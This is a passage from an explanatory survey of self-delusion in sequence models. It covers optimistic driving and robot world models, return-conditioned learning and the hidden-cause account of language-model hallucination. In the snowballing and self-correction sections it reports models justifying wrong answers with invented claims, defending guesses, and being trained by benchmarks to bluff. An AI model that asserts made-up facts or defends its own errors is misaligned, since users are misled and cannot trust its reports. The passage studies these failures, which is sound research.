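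Control engineers had long built adaptive systems without distinguishing between conditioning on an action and intervening. Ortega and Braun explain that the two give the same result in the usual approach, because the designer chooses the policy from outside. A model of this kind describes what follows from each action but not how likely the action was, so it has no P(a | θ) that could make an action count as evidence about θ. The danger arises when one model predicts both actions and observations, as a sequence model trained on recorded behaviour does.

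### When the error disappears

The extra factor P(a | θ) causes no error if it is the same for every situation that remains possible. This holds when the expert had no relevant private information. In the second hospital, where doctors toss a coin, the choice of treatment gives no information about the patient, so a model can safely condition on its own choice.

The error also disappears when the model can see the hidden cause. If a player knows where the prize is, the choice of box adds no information, and conditioning gives the same prediction as intervening. In between are cases where the observations reveal the hidden cause only partly. Suppose that each box game comes with a public hint that is right with probability h. The model will follow the hint with probability h, because that is how often the expert's choice agrees with it, and will expect to win every time. Its actual chance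 of winning is h² + (1 − h)²:

| Accuracy of the hint | Wins the model expects | Wins it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 82% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% |

Ortega and colleagues expect observations to be informative enough in many practical domains. That is plausible for a game played on a fully visible board, but they did not measure how common such domains are.

Clear feedback can also correct the error once the model sees the outcome. If the best arm of the bandit paid 99 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent, a loss would divide the odds that the pulled arm is the best one by 99. Even if the model had mistakenly multiplied those odds by 6 when it chose the arm, they would fall to about a sixteenth of their original value. Self-delusion is therefore most persistent when experts' choices reveal a lot about the situation and outcomes reveal little.

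### World models that expect success

Self-delusion can mislead a planner before it takes any action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who always makes a profit, because private information tells them when a stock is about to rise or fall. A model trained on the trades, but not on the private information, will predict a profit whether it buys or sells. As with the hospital's records, a larger model or more of the same data would not help.

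Similarly, a world model for a car or robot uses the current camera view and a possible action to predict what the camera will see next, so that a planner can compare actions before taking one. Its training data come mostly from competent drivers and operators. If the trader's problem also applies to world models, they should predict good outcomes for bad actions, and recent tests have found many that do.

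*ReSim* (2025) reports that driving models trained only on skilled driving predict safe but inaccurate futures when given a dangerous manoeuvre. Yang, Chitta and colleagues added simulated driving to the training data, including clips in which a program chose the steering and speed at random. Without the simulated clips, their model followed given paths less accurately, even ordinary ones.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports a larger failure, using dashcam footage of 100 real crashes. Each model received a frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in only 9 and 12 per cent of the scenes. Most often, the car in their predictions avoided the collision by departing from the given path, for example by slowing down. In one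 scene predicted by Vista, the other vehicle vanished. A new model trained partly on accident videos predicted the collision in 86 per cent of the scenes. Those videos came from the same collection as the test scenes, so training on similar footage may have helped. However, the new model predicted a collision in only 8 per cent of crash-free clips from that collection, so it was not simply predicting crashes for all such footage.

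This optimism affected decisions. The researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van in six trials and had a planner choose between braking and driving on. After the dummy had started to cross, the planner chose to brake 30 per cent of the time with Vista and every time with the new model. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model led the planner to brake unnecessarily in 10 per cent of cases.

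Robot models show the same tendency. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. It then scored 12 model configurations from 0 to 100 on whether the predicted video showed the failure. One model with 2 billion parameters scored 49. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised its score for completing normal tasks from 14 to 92, but lowered its score for showing failures to 23. A version with 14 billion parameters scored only 13 on failures even without that training. The best model, which took its instructions as text, scored 87.

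### Hidden causes or missing cases?

These results match what self-delusion would produce, but something other than a hidden cause could also explain them. Suppose, in an example like the box game, that a cyclist is approaching a junction half the time, visible to the driver but not to the camera. Drivers wait when they see a cyclist and turn when they don't. Every recorded turn is safe, so a model will predict that turning is safe, although a car that always turned would meet a cyclist half the time.

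If the camera can see the cyclist, there is no hidden cause. But the records contain no examples of a driver turning into a cyclist, so they don't determine what the model should predict for that action. The network has to extrapolate from turns that all ended well. This is a failure of positivity, like the one in a hospital that treats every severe case.

The dashcam results suggest that the errors come mainly from cases missing from the training data, because the models predicted safe outcomes even when the coming collision was plain to see. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* attributes this optimism to selection, since drivers resolve most dangerous situations in time and the data therefore contain almost no crashes. *SAFER* (2026), which presents a planner trained partly on simulated failures, likewise holds that a driving world model is reliable only within the range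 of its training data.

A robot experiment suggests that adding failures to the training data is not enough, and that it matters how those failures come about. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 484 action sequences that had failed in a simulator. A model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success for 80 per cent of them. The researchers then took successful demonstrations, altered the actions from some point on, ran the altered versions, and trained on the results. Four models retrained this way predicted success for an average of 38 per cent of the failed sequences. However, one of the four also wrongly predicted failure more often, with the rate rising from 31 to 38 per cent of the sequences that really succeeded.

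Lower optimism can mean that a model has become pessimistic about everything. On one set of longer tasks, the models predicted success for under 3 per cent of failing sequences, but they also predicted failure for 99 per cent of successful ones. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how much higher a model rated successful actions than failing ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a comparison with equal numbers of failures, the gap was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations and 0.014 after training on failures that the robot's own policy happened to produce.

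When a robot fails during ordinary work, its action and the circumstances vary together, so the record doesn't show which caused the failure. Altering a successful demonstration changes only the action and keeps the starting point fixed. This adds a missing case to the data and also breaks any link between the action and a hidden cause, so the experiment doesn't show which of these two effects helped more. Xu and colleagues do not claim to have identified a causal mechanism inside the models.

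## What goes wrong when a model is asked to act as if it will succeed?

World models can predict success too often because their training data contain few failures, while other models take success as an instruction. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a sequence model on recorded attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks. Before each recorded action, they inserted the total reward the attempt earned from that point on. The model learned to predict the action from this number and the preceding events. To use the model, someone enters a desired total and, after each action, reduces that total by the reward just earned.

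This method, return conditioning, treats choosing good actions as a prediction problem, and it can do better than the people or programs it learned from. In one demonstration, a model trained only on random walks through a network found the shortest paths when asked for the highest return. On nine sets of simulated walking and running data, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for behaviour cloning and 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller network without a transformer does about as well on most such tasks, so the conditioning seems to matter more than the architecture.

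### A gamble that pays 10

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The player picks each half the time. Among the recorded attempts that earned 10,

P(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

A model asked for 10 will therefore always gamble, and it will earn 1 on average. The player who chose at random averaged 3.

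Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. For an action a in situation s, and a requested return g,

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The model weights each action by how often it led to exactly the requested return. It ignores the action's other outcomes, such as the nine gambles in ten that paid nothing.

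The return is a collider, because both the action and luck affect it. Across all the records, a gamble wins one time in ten, but among the attempts that earned 10, every gamble won. Conditioning on the return therefore makes the effect of luck look like an effect of the action, and the model can copy only the action. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high return may come from an opponent's weak play, which is a form of luck in games.

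Luck is a hidden cause here, but it did not influence the player's choice, so it does not confound the records as severity did in the hospital. Averaging the payments after each action gives 5 and 1, the correct interventional figures. The error comes from asking which action usually preceded a result instead of what usually follows an action.

Asking for 5 would solve the problem in this case, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best achievable average. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users generally set the target above the theoretical maximum, and that setting it too high or too low hurts performance.

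Sometimes no target outcome will make the model reliably choose the best action. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added here, one slot machine wins 90 per cent of the time and another wins 10 per cent. The recorded players used the better machine only 10 per cent of the time, so each machine produced half of their wins (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A model asked to win will therefore pick each machine half the time and win half its games. A model asked to lose would win even less often.

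Return conditioning works best where luck plays no part, because a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound for environments that are nearly deterministic. Suppose that each step has at most a probability ε of departing from its usual result, and that a share α of the recorded attempts reached the target. Then over H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the model's average return falls short of the target by at most

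ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The bound gets weaker as the target gets rarer, since a rare result is more likely to have come from luck.

### Taking the luck out of the target

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that standard benchmarks hid this weakness because most of them are deterministic or nearly so. They built three tasks in which chance matters. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles lose on average. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain each action equally often, a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 used this gamble. Copying those attempts gives an average reward of −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17.

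Paster and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, a model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded. In the earlier example, the goal "earned 10" fails this test because knowing it was reached raises the gamble's chance of winning from 0.1 to 1, while the goal "chose an action that earns 5 on average" passes.

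Their method, ESPER, looks for goals of the second kind. One network sorts the recorded attempts into clusters, and another uses the cluster labels to help predict what the environment will do next. Training penalises labels that improve these predictions, because they contain information about luck, and rewards labels that help predict the player's actions. ESPER then replaces each attempt's return with its cluster's average return. In the earlier example, ideal clusters would give every gamble an average return of 1 and every safe action an average return of 5.

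The best possible average on each of these tasks is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2048, a sliding puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the third task, Connect Four against an unreliable opponent, ESPER scored 0.99 and CQL 0.61. Paster and colleagues give inconsistent scores for the Decision Transformer on this task, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. On 2048, the Decision Transformer played no better when trained on all five million frames than on 5 per cent of them, as one would expect if the error comes from conditioning on luck.

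Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER does not account for luck in the rewards themselves and can blend two quite different behaviours that have the same average return. Their method learns a summary of each attempt's future, called z. Once everything up to and including an action is known, z must add no information about the reward or situation that follows. A separate network estimates the average return for each z. Before acting, the model samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest estimate.

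They proved that these estimates equal the average returns the model will actually get if training succeeds perfectly and the environment responds to actions as it did in the records. On a version of the two slot machines with 1,000 recorded pulls, return conditioning always split its choices evenly, while their method came close to the best possible result. In a game about crossing slippery ice, the methods performed similarly when 30 per cent of the recorded actions were random. At 70 per cent, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over behaviour cloning, while their method still learned to play reasonably well.

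Neither method fixes self-delusion. In the records of the box game, every box the expert opened contained the prize, so both methods would predict a win whichever box the model chose. But the model lacks the expert's private information and can choose an empty box, so the condition that the environment responds as it did in the records fails. The methods remove the effect of luck after an action, but not the effect of private information on the choice of action.

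A robot model from Physical Intelligence uses another way to average out luck. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained a network to estimate how well an attempt would go from each situation. They then conditioned the robot's actions on whether each action had improved on that estimate, rather than on the total return. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, the full procedure more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures. That procedure also included human corrections and practice on real robots, so the gains do not measure the effect of this conditioning alone.

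### When imitating success is safe

Despite these failures, people often improve models by training them on successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) explains why this can work. If success is a yes-or-no result and is what the user actually wants, imitating the successful attempts exactly never lowers the success rate. In the slot machine example, it raises the rate from 18 to 50 per cent.

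But the improvement can be tiny. Russo gives an example in which two machines win with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the recorded player uses them equally. Imitating only the winning plays raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is one per cent of the gain from always using the better machine. For a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their squared mean, here 0.005² / 0.5² = 0.0001.

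To apply this result to payments, we can label each attempt a success with probability equal to its return divided by 10. The safe action then succeeds half the time, and the gamble succeeds a tenth of the time. Five in six successes come from the safe action, and copying the successful attempts earns 4.33 on average, up from 3. This 44 per cent gain matches the formula, which gives 0.2² / 0.3² = 0.44.

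Asking for 10 instead treats a guaranteed 5 as a failure. Russo calls such a criterion a proxy and shows that it can help or harm. In a simulation with 100 machines, one reliably paid about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but often paid close to 0 or 1. Counting only fairly high payments as successes made the reliable machine easier to pick out, so imitation improved more than with the faithful labels. When the threshold was too high, imitation favoured the volatile machines and did worse than choosing at random.

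Russo notes that fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers is also a form of success conditioning. Adding a word to a text has a predictable result, so the environment adds no randomness while the model writes. A conversation partner's replies can add some, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks in which chance matters.

### Expecting to play badly later

Even without luck, a good result depends on what the player does next. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

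Suppose that a model learns from players who choose at random. After an opening diamond, they win only a quarter of the time, because they must happen to choose two more diamonds. After an opening heart they win half the time. Hence

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model asked to win opens with a heart two times in three. If it opens with a diamond, it always plays two more diamonds, because every recorded winner who opened with a diamond did the same. It would therefore win every game by opening with a diamond, but it chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest.

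Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The hidden cause is the recorded player's strategy. The model treats a possible action as evidence about who is playing, and therefore about how well the rest of the game will go. This differs from self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the situation it is in.

The problem can be much worse in longer games. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task in which the better opening leads to larger rewards, but the recorded players rarely make the right moves after it and do much better after the worse opening. Over 20 steps, only a target above 10 would make the model favour the better opening, and fewer than one recorded attempt in ten billion would reach it. A method that estimates the value of individual moves could instead combine good moves from different attempts.

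### Retraining on the model's own wins

A model can correct the mistake in the card game by learning from its own games. After the first round of conditioning, it wins every game that it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart. Each further round of training on its wins therefore doubles the odds of a diamond:

| Source of the winning games | Chance that the new model opens with a diamond | Chance that it wins |
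|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model after one round | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Model after two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Model after three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this process leads to an optimal strategy in the limit. Their theorem covers tasks with a fixed starting point and a limited number of steps, situations and actions. Success must be a yes-or-no result whose probability depends only on the final situation and action. The original players must have had some chance of taking every action in every situation, and each round must reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly.

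With finite data, a good action can disappear from the training games by chance. If the first round used only ten of the random players' winning games, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that none of them opened with a diamond. A model that copied those games exactly would never open with a diamond. Russo raises the same concern, because success conditioning does not force a model to explore.

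Retraining would not help the gambler who asked for 10 either, because gambling is the optimal strategy if success means receiving 10. The theorem guarantees only that the model will find that strategy. Weighting attempts by how much they earned avoids this problem. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that repeated imitation with such weights finds the best policy if the learner can represent every policy exactly.

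The guarantees are weaker when one model must learn to follow many different requests. Such a model treats each attempt as an example of how to reach the result it produced, even if the request was for something else. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated training of this kind reaches the optimum in deterministic environments and, under certain conditions, comes close to it in almost deterministic ones. In other environments, a small change in the probabilities can cause a sudden change in how well the model reaches its goals.

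### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with a small transformer that learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random, and then fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games, in which it always moved first. A win scored 1 and a draw 1/2. They measured incoherence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions when it was asked to win and when it was not.

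| Model asked to win | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better after each round, but when it moved first, its incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. Douglas and colleagues explain that their theory predicts better play, but greater coherence only in the limit. In the card game, play improves every time, but for the first card alone, the divergence between the current strategy and the one conditioned on winning starts at 0.057, rises to 0.059, and then falls to 0.057 and 0.044.

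The higher scores may also have another cause. Games that end after five moves make up 0.6 per cent of all possible games but 9.5 per cent of games between random players. If the training gave every possible game equal weight, the model initially learned the wrong probabilities for its opponent's moves. Fine-tuning on real games would have corrected them, and this alone could have improved its play.

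## Do hidden causes explain why language models make things up?

A language model acts by writing, and each word it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. It could therefore treat its own words as evidence, like the player in the box game who took a random choice of box as a sign of where the prize was. This might help explain why language models state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

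According to the hidden-cause hypothesis, language models make things up because they imitate writers who had information that the models lack. People usually write down a date or a name because they know it, often from a source that their text does not show. A model trained on such text learns to state dates and names about as often as people do, even where it lacks the information they had. It also learns that a stated date is usually right, so after writing a guess it continues as if somebody who knew the date had written it.

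### When the model wrote one of the words

Ortega and colleagues derive the second part of the hypothesis for a text of four words. A user enters the first word, x₁, the model writes the second, x₂, and the user enters the third, x₃. The model then predicts the fourth, x₄. The variable θ stands for what the writers of the training text knew or intended but did not write down.

If people had written all of the first three words, the prediction would be

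P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) = Σ_θ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) × P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃)

with

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

But the model chose x₂ without knowing θ, so its word is an intervention, like the choice of box, and the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) drops out:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The probabilities of θ differ in the two cases, so P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) generally differs from P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃). A model trained on human text learns only the first.

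Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that, while answering a question about a research paper, guesses at random that "Maxwell" wrote it. The model then predicts the next words from text that names Maxwell as the author, so it may go on to defend the guess.

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose four people are equally likely to have written a paper, and that people who name its author are right 94 per cent of the time and name each of the other three 2 per cent of the time. After the model writes "Maxwell", the user mentions a detail that is three times as likely if somebody else wrote the paper.

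| Chance that Maxwell is the author | Name counted as evidence | Name treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After the model writes "Maxwell" | 94% | 25% |
| After the user's reply | 84% | 10% |

If the model assigns the name a probability of 10 per cent, it should take the name back, but at 84 per cent it is more likely to add Maxwell's university and other publications.

The two predictions would hardly differ if the user had pasted in the paper's title page, as with an accurate hint in the box game. Ortega and colleagues show what can happen when the text is ambiguous by imagining a fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers every time the customer asks what is on the menu, even though the customer has corrected it twice. They also warn that if a model's text ends up on the web and in later training data, retraining will confirm the model's delusions.

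### Guessing like someone who knows

Treating the name as an intervention changes only the text that comes after it. The model would still have picked one of the four authors at random, and the derivation does not explain why it output a name instead of "I don't know".

Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) argues that language models make things up because training on human text is a form of behaviour cloning, and the people a model copies may know more than it does. They seldom need to ask a question or admit ignorance, so the model seldom does either. Suppose that writers know the answer to 95 per cent of some kind of question and admit it when they don't, while the model knows only 60 per cent. To match the text, the model must write "I don't know" 5 per cent of the time, so it has to guess the answers to at least 35 per cent of the questions.

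Gao puts the point in one line of probability. If h is what the writer knew, then

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) × P(h)

Sampling a text from P(x) gives the same result as guessing h at random and then writing as someone who had observed h. Gao calls this a silent failure, because the model gives no sign that it has filled a gap with a guess. The opposite can happen when the model has more information than the people it imitates. It would then output requests for information it doesn't need, or fail to use information it has.

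The model may lack a skill rather than a fact. Gao gives the example of a person who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. A model that is worse at arithmetic but copies this person will use the calculator too rarely, even though both have the same information. Gao considered the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 instances of this problem, but the post contains no experiment that rules out other causes.

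### Snowballing errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment on how one error leads to another, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime (it always was), a third whether a senator from a given state had attended a given college (none had), and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities (it never did).

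ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95 per cent of the time. On average, ChatGPT was correct 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 17 per cent. They then justified their wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. When the researchers asked about these claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent.

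The models therefore made claims after a wrong first word that they would otherwise have rejected, as the hypothesis predicts. But two other explanations don't involve what the writers knew. Zhang and colleagues explain the result more simply, by saying that models learn to continue a text consistently. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly attributes snowballing to associations between words, which get stronger when a wrong answer is repeated.

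The questions about primes and flights also contained all the necessary facts, but the models lacked the working. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer cannot do such a long calculation in the single step before its first word, whereas a person would work out the answer before writing "yes" or "no". That unwritten working is a hidden cause in Gao's broad sense, but a model can recover it by doing the calculation.

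Asking the models to think step by step removed their errors on the senator questions and reduced their error rates to at most 10 per cent on primes and 30 per cent on flights. However, about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a claim that it could correctly identify as false when asked about it separately.

### The same error from a model and from a user

If a model trusts a statement because an assistant wrote it, it should be slower to correct an error in its own reply than the same error in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by inserting identical errors in both places. Some were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, and others were faulty steps in longer solutions. For each model, Tsui calculated a "blind spot":

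1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. If a model with a blind spot of that size recovered from 80 in 100 errors made by users, it would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own text.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the example conversations that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In five common collections, the typical answer contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. This fits the hidden-cause hypothesis, because in conversations where assistants are nearly always right, the fact that an assistant said something is strong evidence that it is true.

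A model could behave the same way without believing the error at all, if it had learned that assistants don't interrupt themselves. Recognizing that 1 + 1 is not 3 requires no hidden information, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent without any training. But that result does not rule out the hypothesis, because people write "wait" when they have noticed a mistake, so the word is itself evidence that the previous statement was wrong.

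Tsui points out another weakness in the comparison. The model's own error comes in the middle of a reply it has to continue, while the user's error comes before a fresh reply, so the test cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that work on remedies has not formally explained why producing a word makes an error in it harder for the model to detect.

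The effect was also much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. The models could have caught those errors themselves, but they may not have known the right answers to the rest.

### Earlier answers in long conversations

Errors in a model's earlier replies can also affect its later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total, adding one word's number per turn. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Models were less accurate at the hundredth turn when more of their earlier answers were wrong, even though they were scored only on whether they had correctly updated the previous total.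 Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after an error-free history but also got worse as errors increased.

The writer's competence may be a hidden cause. A page full of arithmetic mistakes probably comes from a careless person who will make more, so a model that predicts human text well should predict more mistakes. This resembles the card game, where the model treated a card as evidence about who was playing. When a model follows mistakes with more mistakes, that is evidence that it conditions on its own output, but not that it takes its own guesses for facts.

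Tests on newer models and more ordinary tasks have had mixed results. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models do worse when a user reveals a request bit by bit, partly because they answer too early and then rely on their wrong attempts. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Revealing the request bit by bit lowered average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by between 0.14 (Luna) and 0.22 (Qwen3-14B).

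Li and colleagues then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again:

| | Change in score |
|---|---|
| All models and tasks | +0.027 |
| Choosing the right function calls | +0.223 |
| Writing code | −0.133 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 |

The average gain is about a seventh of the average loss from revealing the request gradually. On tasks with a right-or-wrong result, the replacement turned 51 per cent of failures into successes, but also turned 15 per cent of successes into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. In a check on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies still raised the score by 0.36 more than trying again with the replies in place.

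Deleting a reply is a rough substitute for treating it as an intervention. A model that treated an earlier draft of a program as an intervention could still build on the draft, without taking its existence as evidence that it was right. Deletion removes the useful work along with the misleading evidence, which may be why it made results on code worse. The gain of 0.027 is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm self-delusion does. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that leaving out all of an assistant's earlier replies sometimes doesn't make the conversation worse.

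### Statistical error and tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without hidden causes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only from text that mentions it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. An earlier version of the result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

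Their general theorem links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false answers. With V for the number of valid answers,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

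The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model marks them all as false and gets half the test wrong. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so by the theorem its error rate when writing is at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

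A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would predict its training text badly if the writers usually gave a date, and δ would be large. The theorem takes as given how often writers admit ignorance. Gao's argument helps explain why they might rarely do so, since people who write about a birthday generally know it.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models keep guessing after later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score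 only if the guess is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

### What would tell the explanations apart

According to Kalai and colleagues, a model that perfectly matched error-free training text would make no errors, although it would need a prohibitive amount of data. This is true for fixed facts such as birthdays, but not when the right answer depends on something missing from the prompt. Suppose a model learns from radiologists' reports but never sees the X-rays. Even if every report is true, a model that matched them perfectly would respond to a request for a new patient's report by inventing a plausible one that is often false. Kalai and colleagues leave such "hidden context" for future work.

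| | Hidden causes | Statistical error and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Far more text of the same kind | Errors remain wherever the text omits what its writers knew | Errors about fixed facts fade |
| Tests that penalise wrong answers | Fewer guesses, but the model may still defend those it makes | Fewer guesses |
| After a wrong guess | The model becomes more confident in the guess | No prediction |

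The last row offers the clearest test, if it also rules out a general tendency to stay consistent. Researchers could ask a model to name the author of an obscure paper and to predict a future coin toss, then compare the probability it assigns to each guess before and after writing it. People who name an author usually know who wrote the paper, but people who predict a coin toss never know how it will land. If hidden causes are responsible, the probability should therefore rise sharply for the author and stay at one half for the coin. If the model just tends to stay consistent with what it has written, the probability should rise for both.

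Zhang, Tsui, Sinha, Li and their colleagues counted errors and corrections, but did not vary how much people usually know about the kind of statement in question.

### Further training changes the conditions

The hypothesis assumes that a model learned what tends to follow a confident statement by training on text from informed writers. Developers now also train models on text the models wrote themselves, and reward them for answers that are correct or that people prefer. In that text a confident statement is sometimes a bad guess, and the model can lose reward by building on it. The strength of a statement as evidence then depends partly on how reliable the model itself is.

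Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training reduces self-delusion in language models, though their experiments used small models and simple games. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu accepts that human feedback narrows the gap between the text a model trained on and the text it produces, but argues that feedback does not address the confounding itself.

The effect of reinforcement learning on first guesses depends on the reward. Gao notes that it should favour a model whose confidence matches its knowledge, because an overconfident model earns less reward. But developers often penalise a model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, which discourages better calibration as much as any other change. If the reward comes from tests that give no credit for "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues describe, training can encourage bluffing.

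Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and train heavily on their own attempts, do much better on the tests of self-correction. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning. After an error in its own reply, it reached the right answer 89 per cent of the time with reasoning and 4.5 per cent without. So training on its own attempts had not removed the problem when the model ran without reasoning.

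In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, too, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. They also noticed that the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Ignoring those answers may be enough to explain the result, because models without reasoning also improved when the researchers removed them.

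## How can a model be trained to treat its own actions as interventions?

Reinforcement learning may weaken self-delusion as a side effect, but Ortega and colleagues also propose a training method that targets it directly. During training, the model makes its own choices, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then tells it what they would have done in the same situation.

### Counterfactual teaching

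The method repeats the following steps over many games:

1. Draw a hidden task at random, such as which arm of a slot machine is best. Show it to the expert but not to the model.
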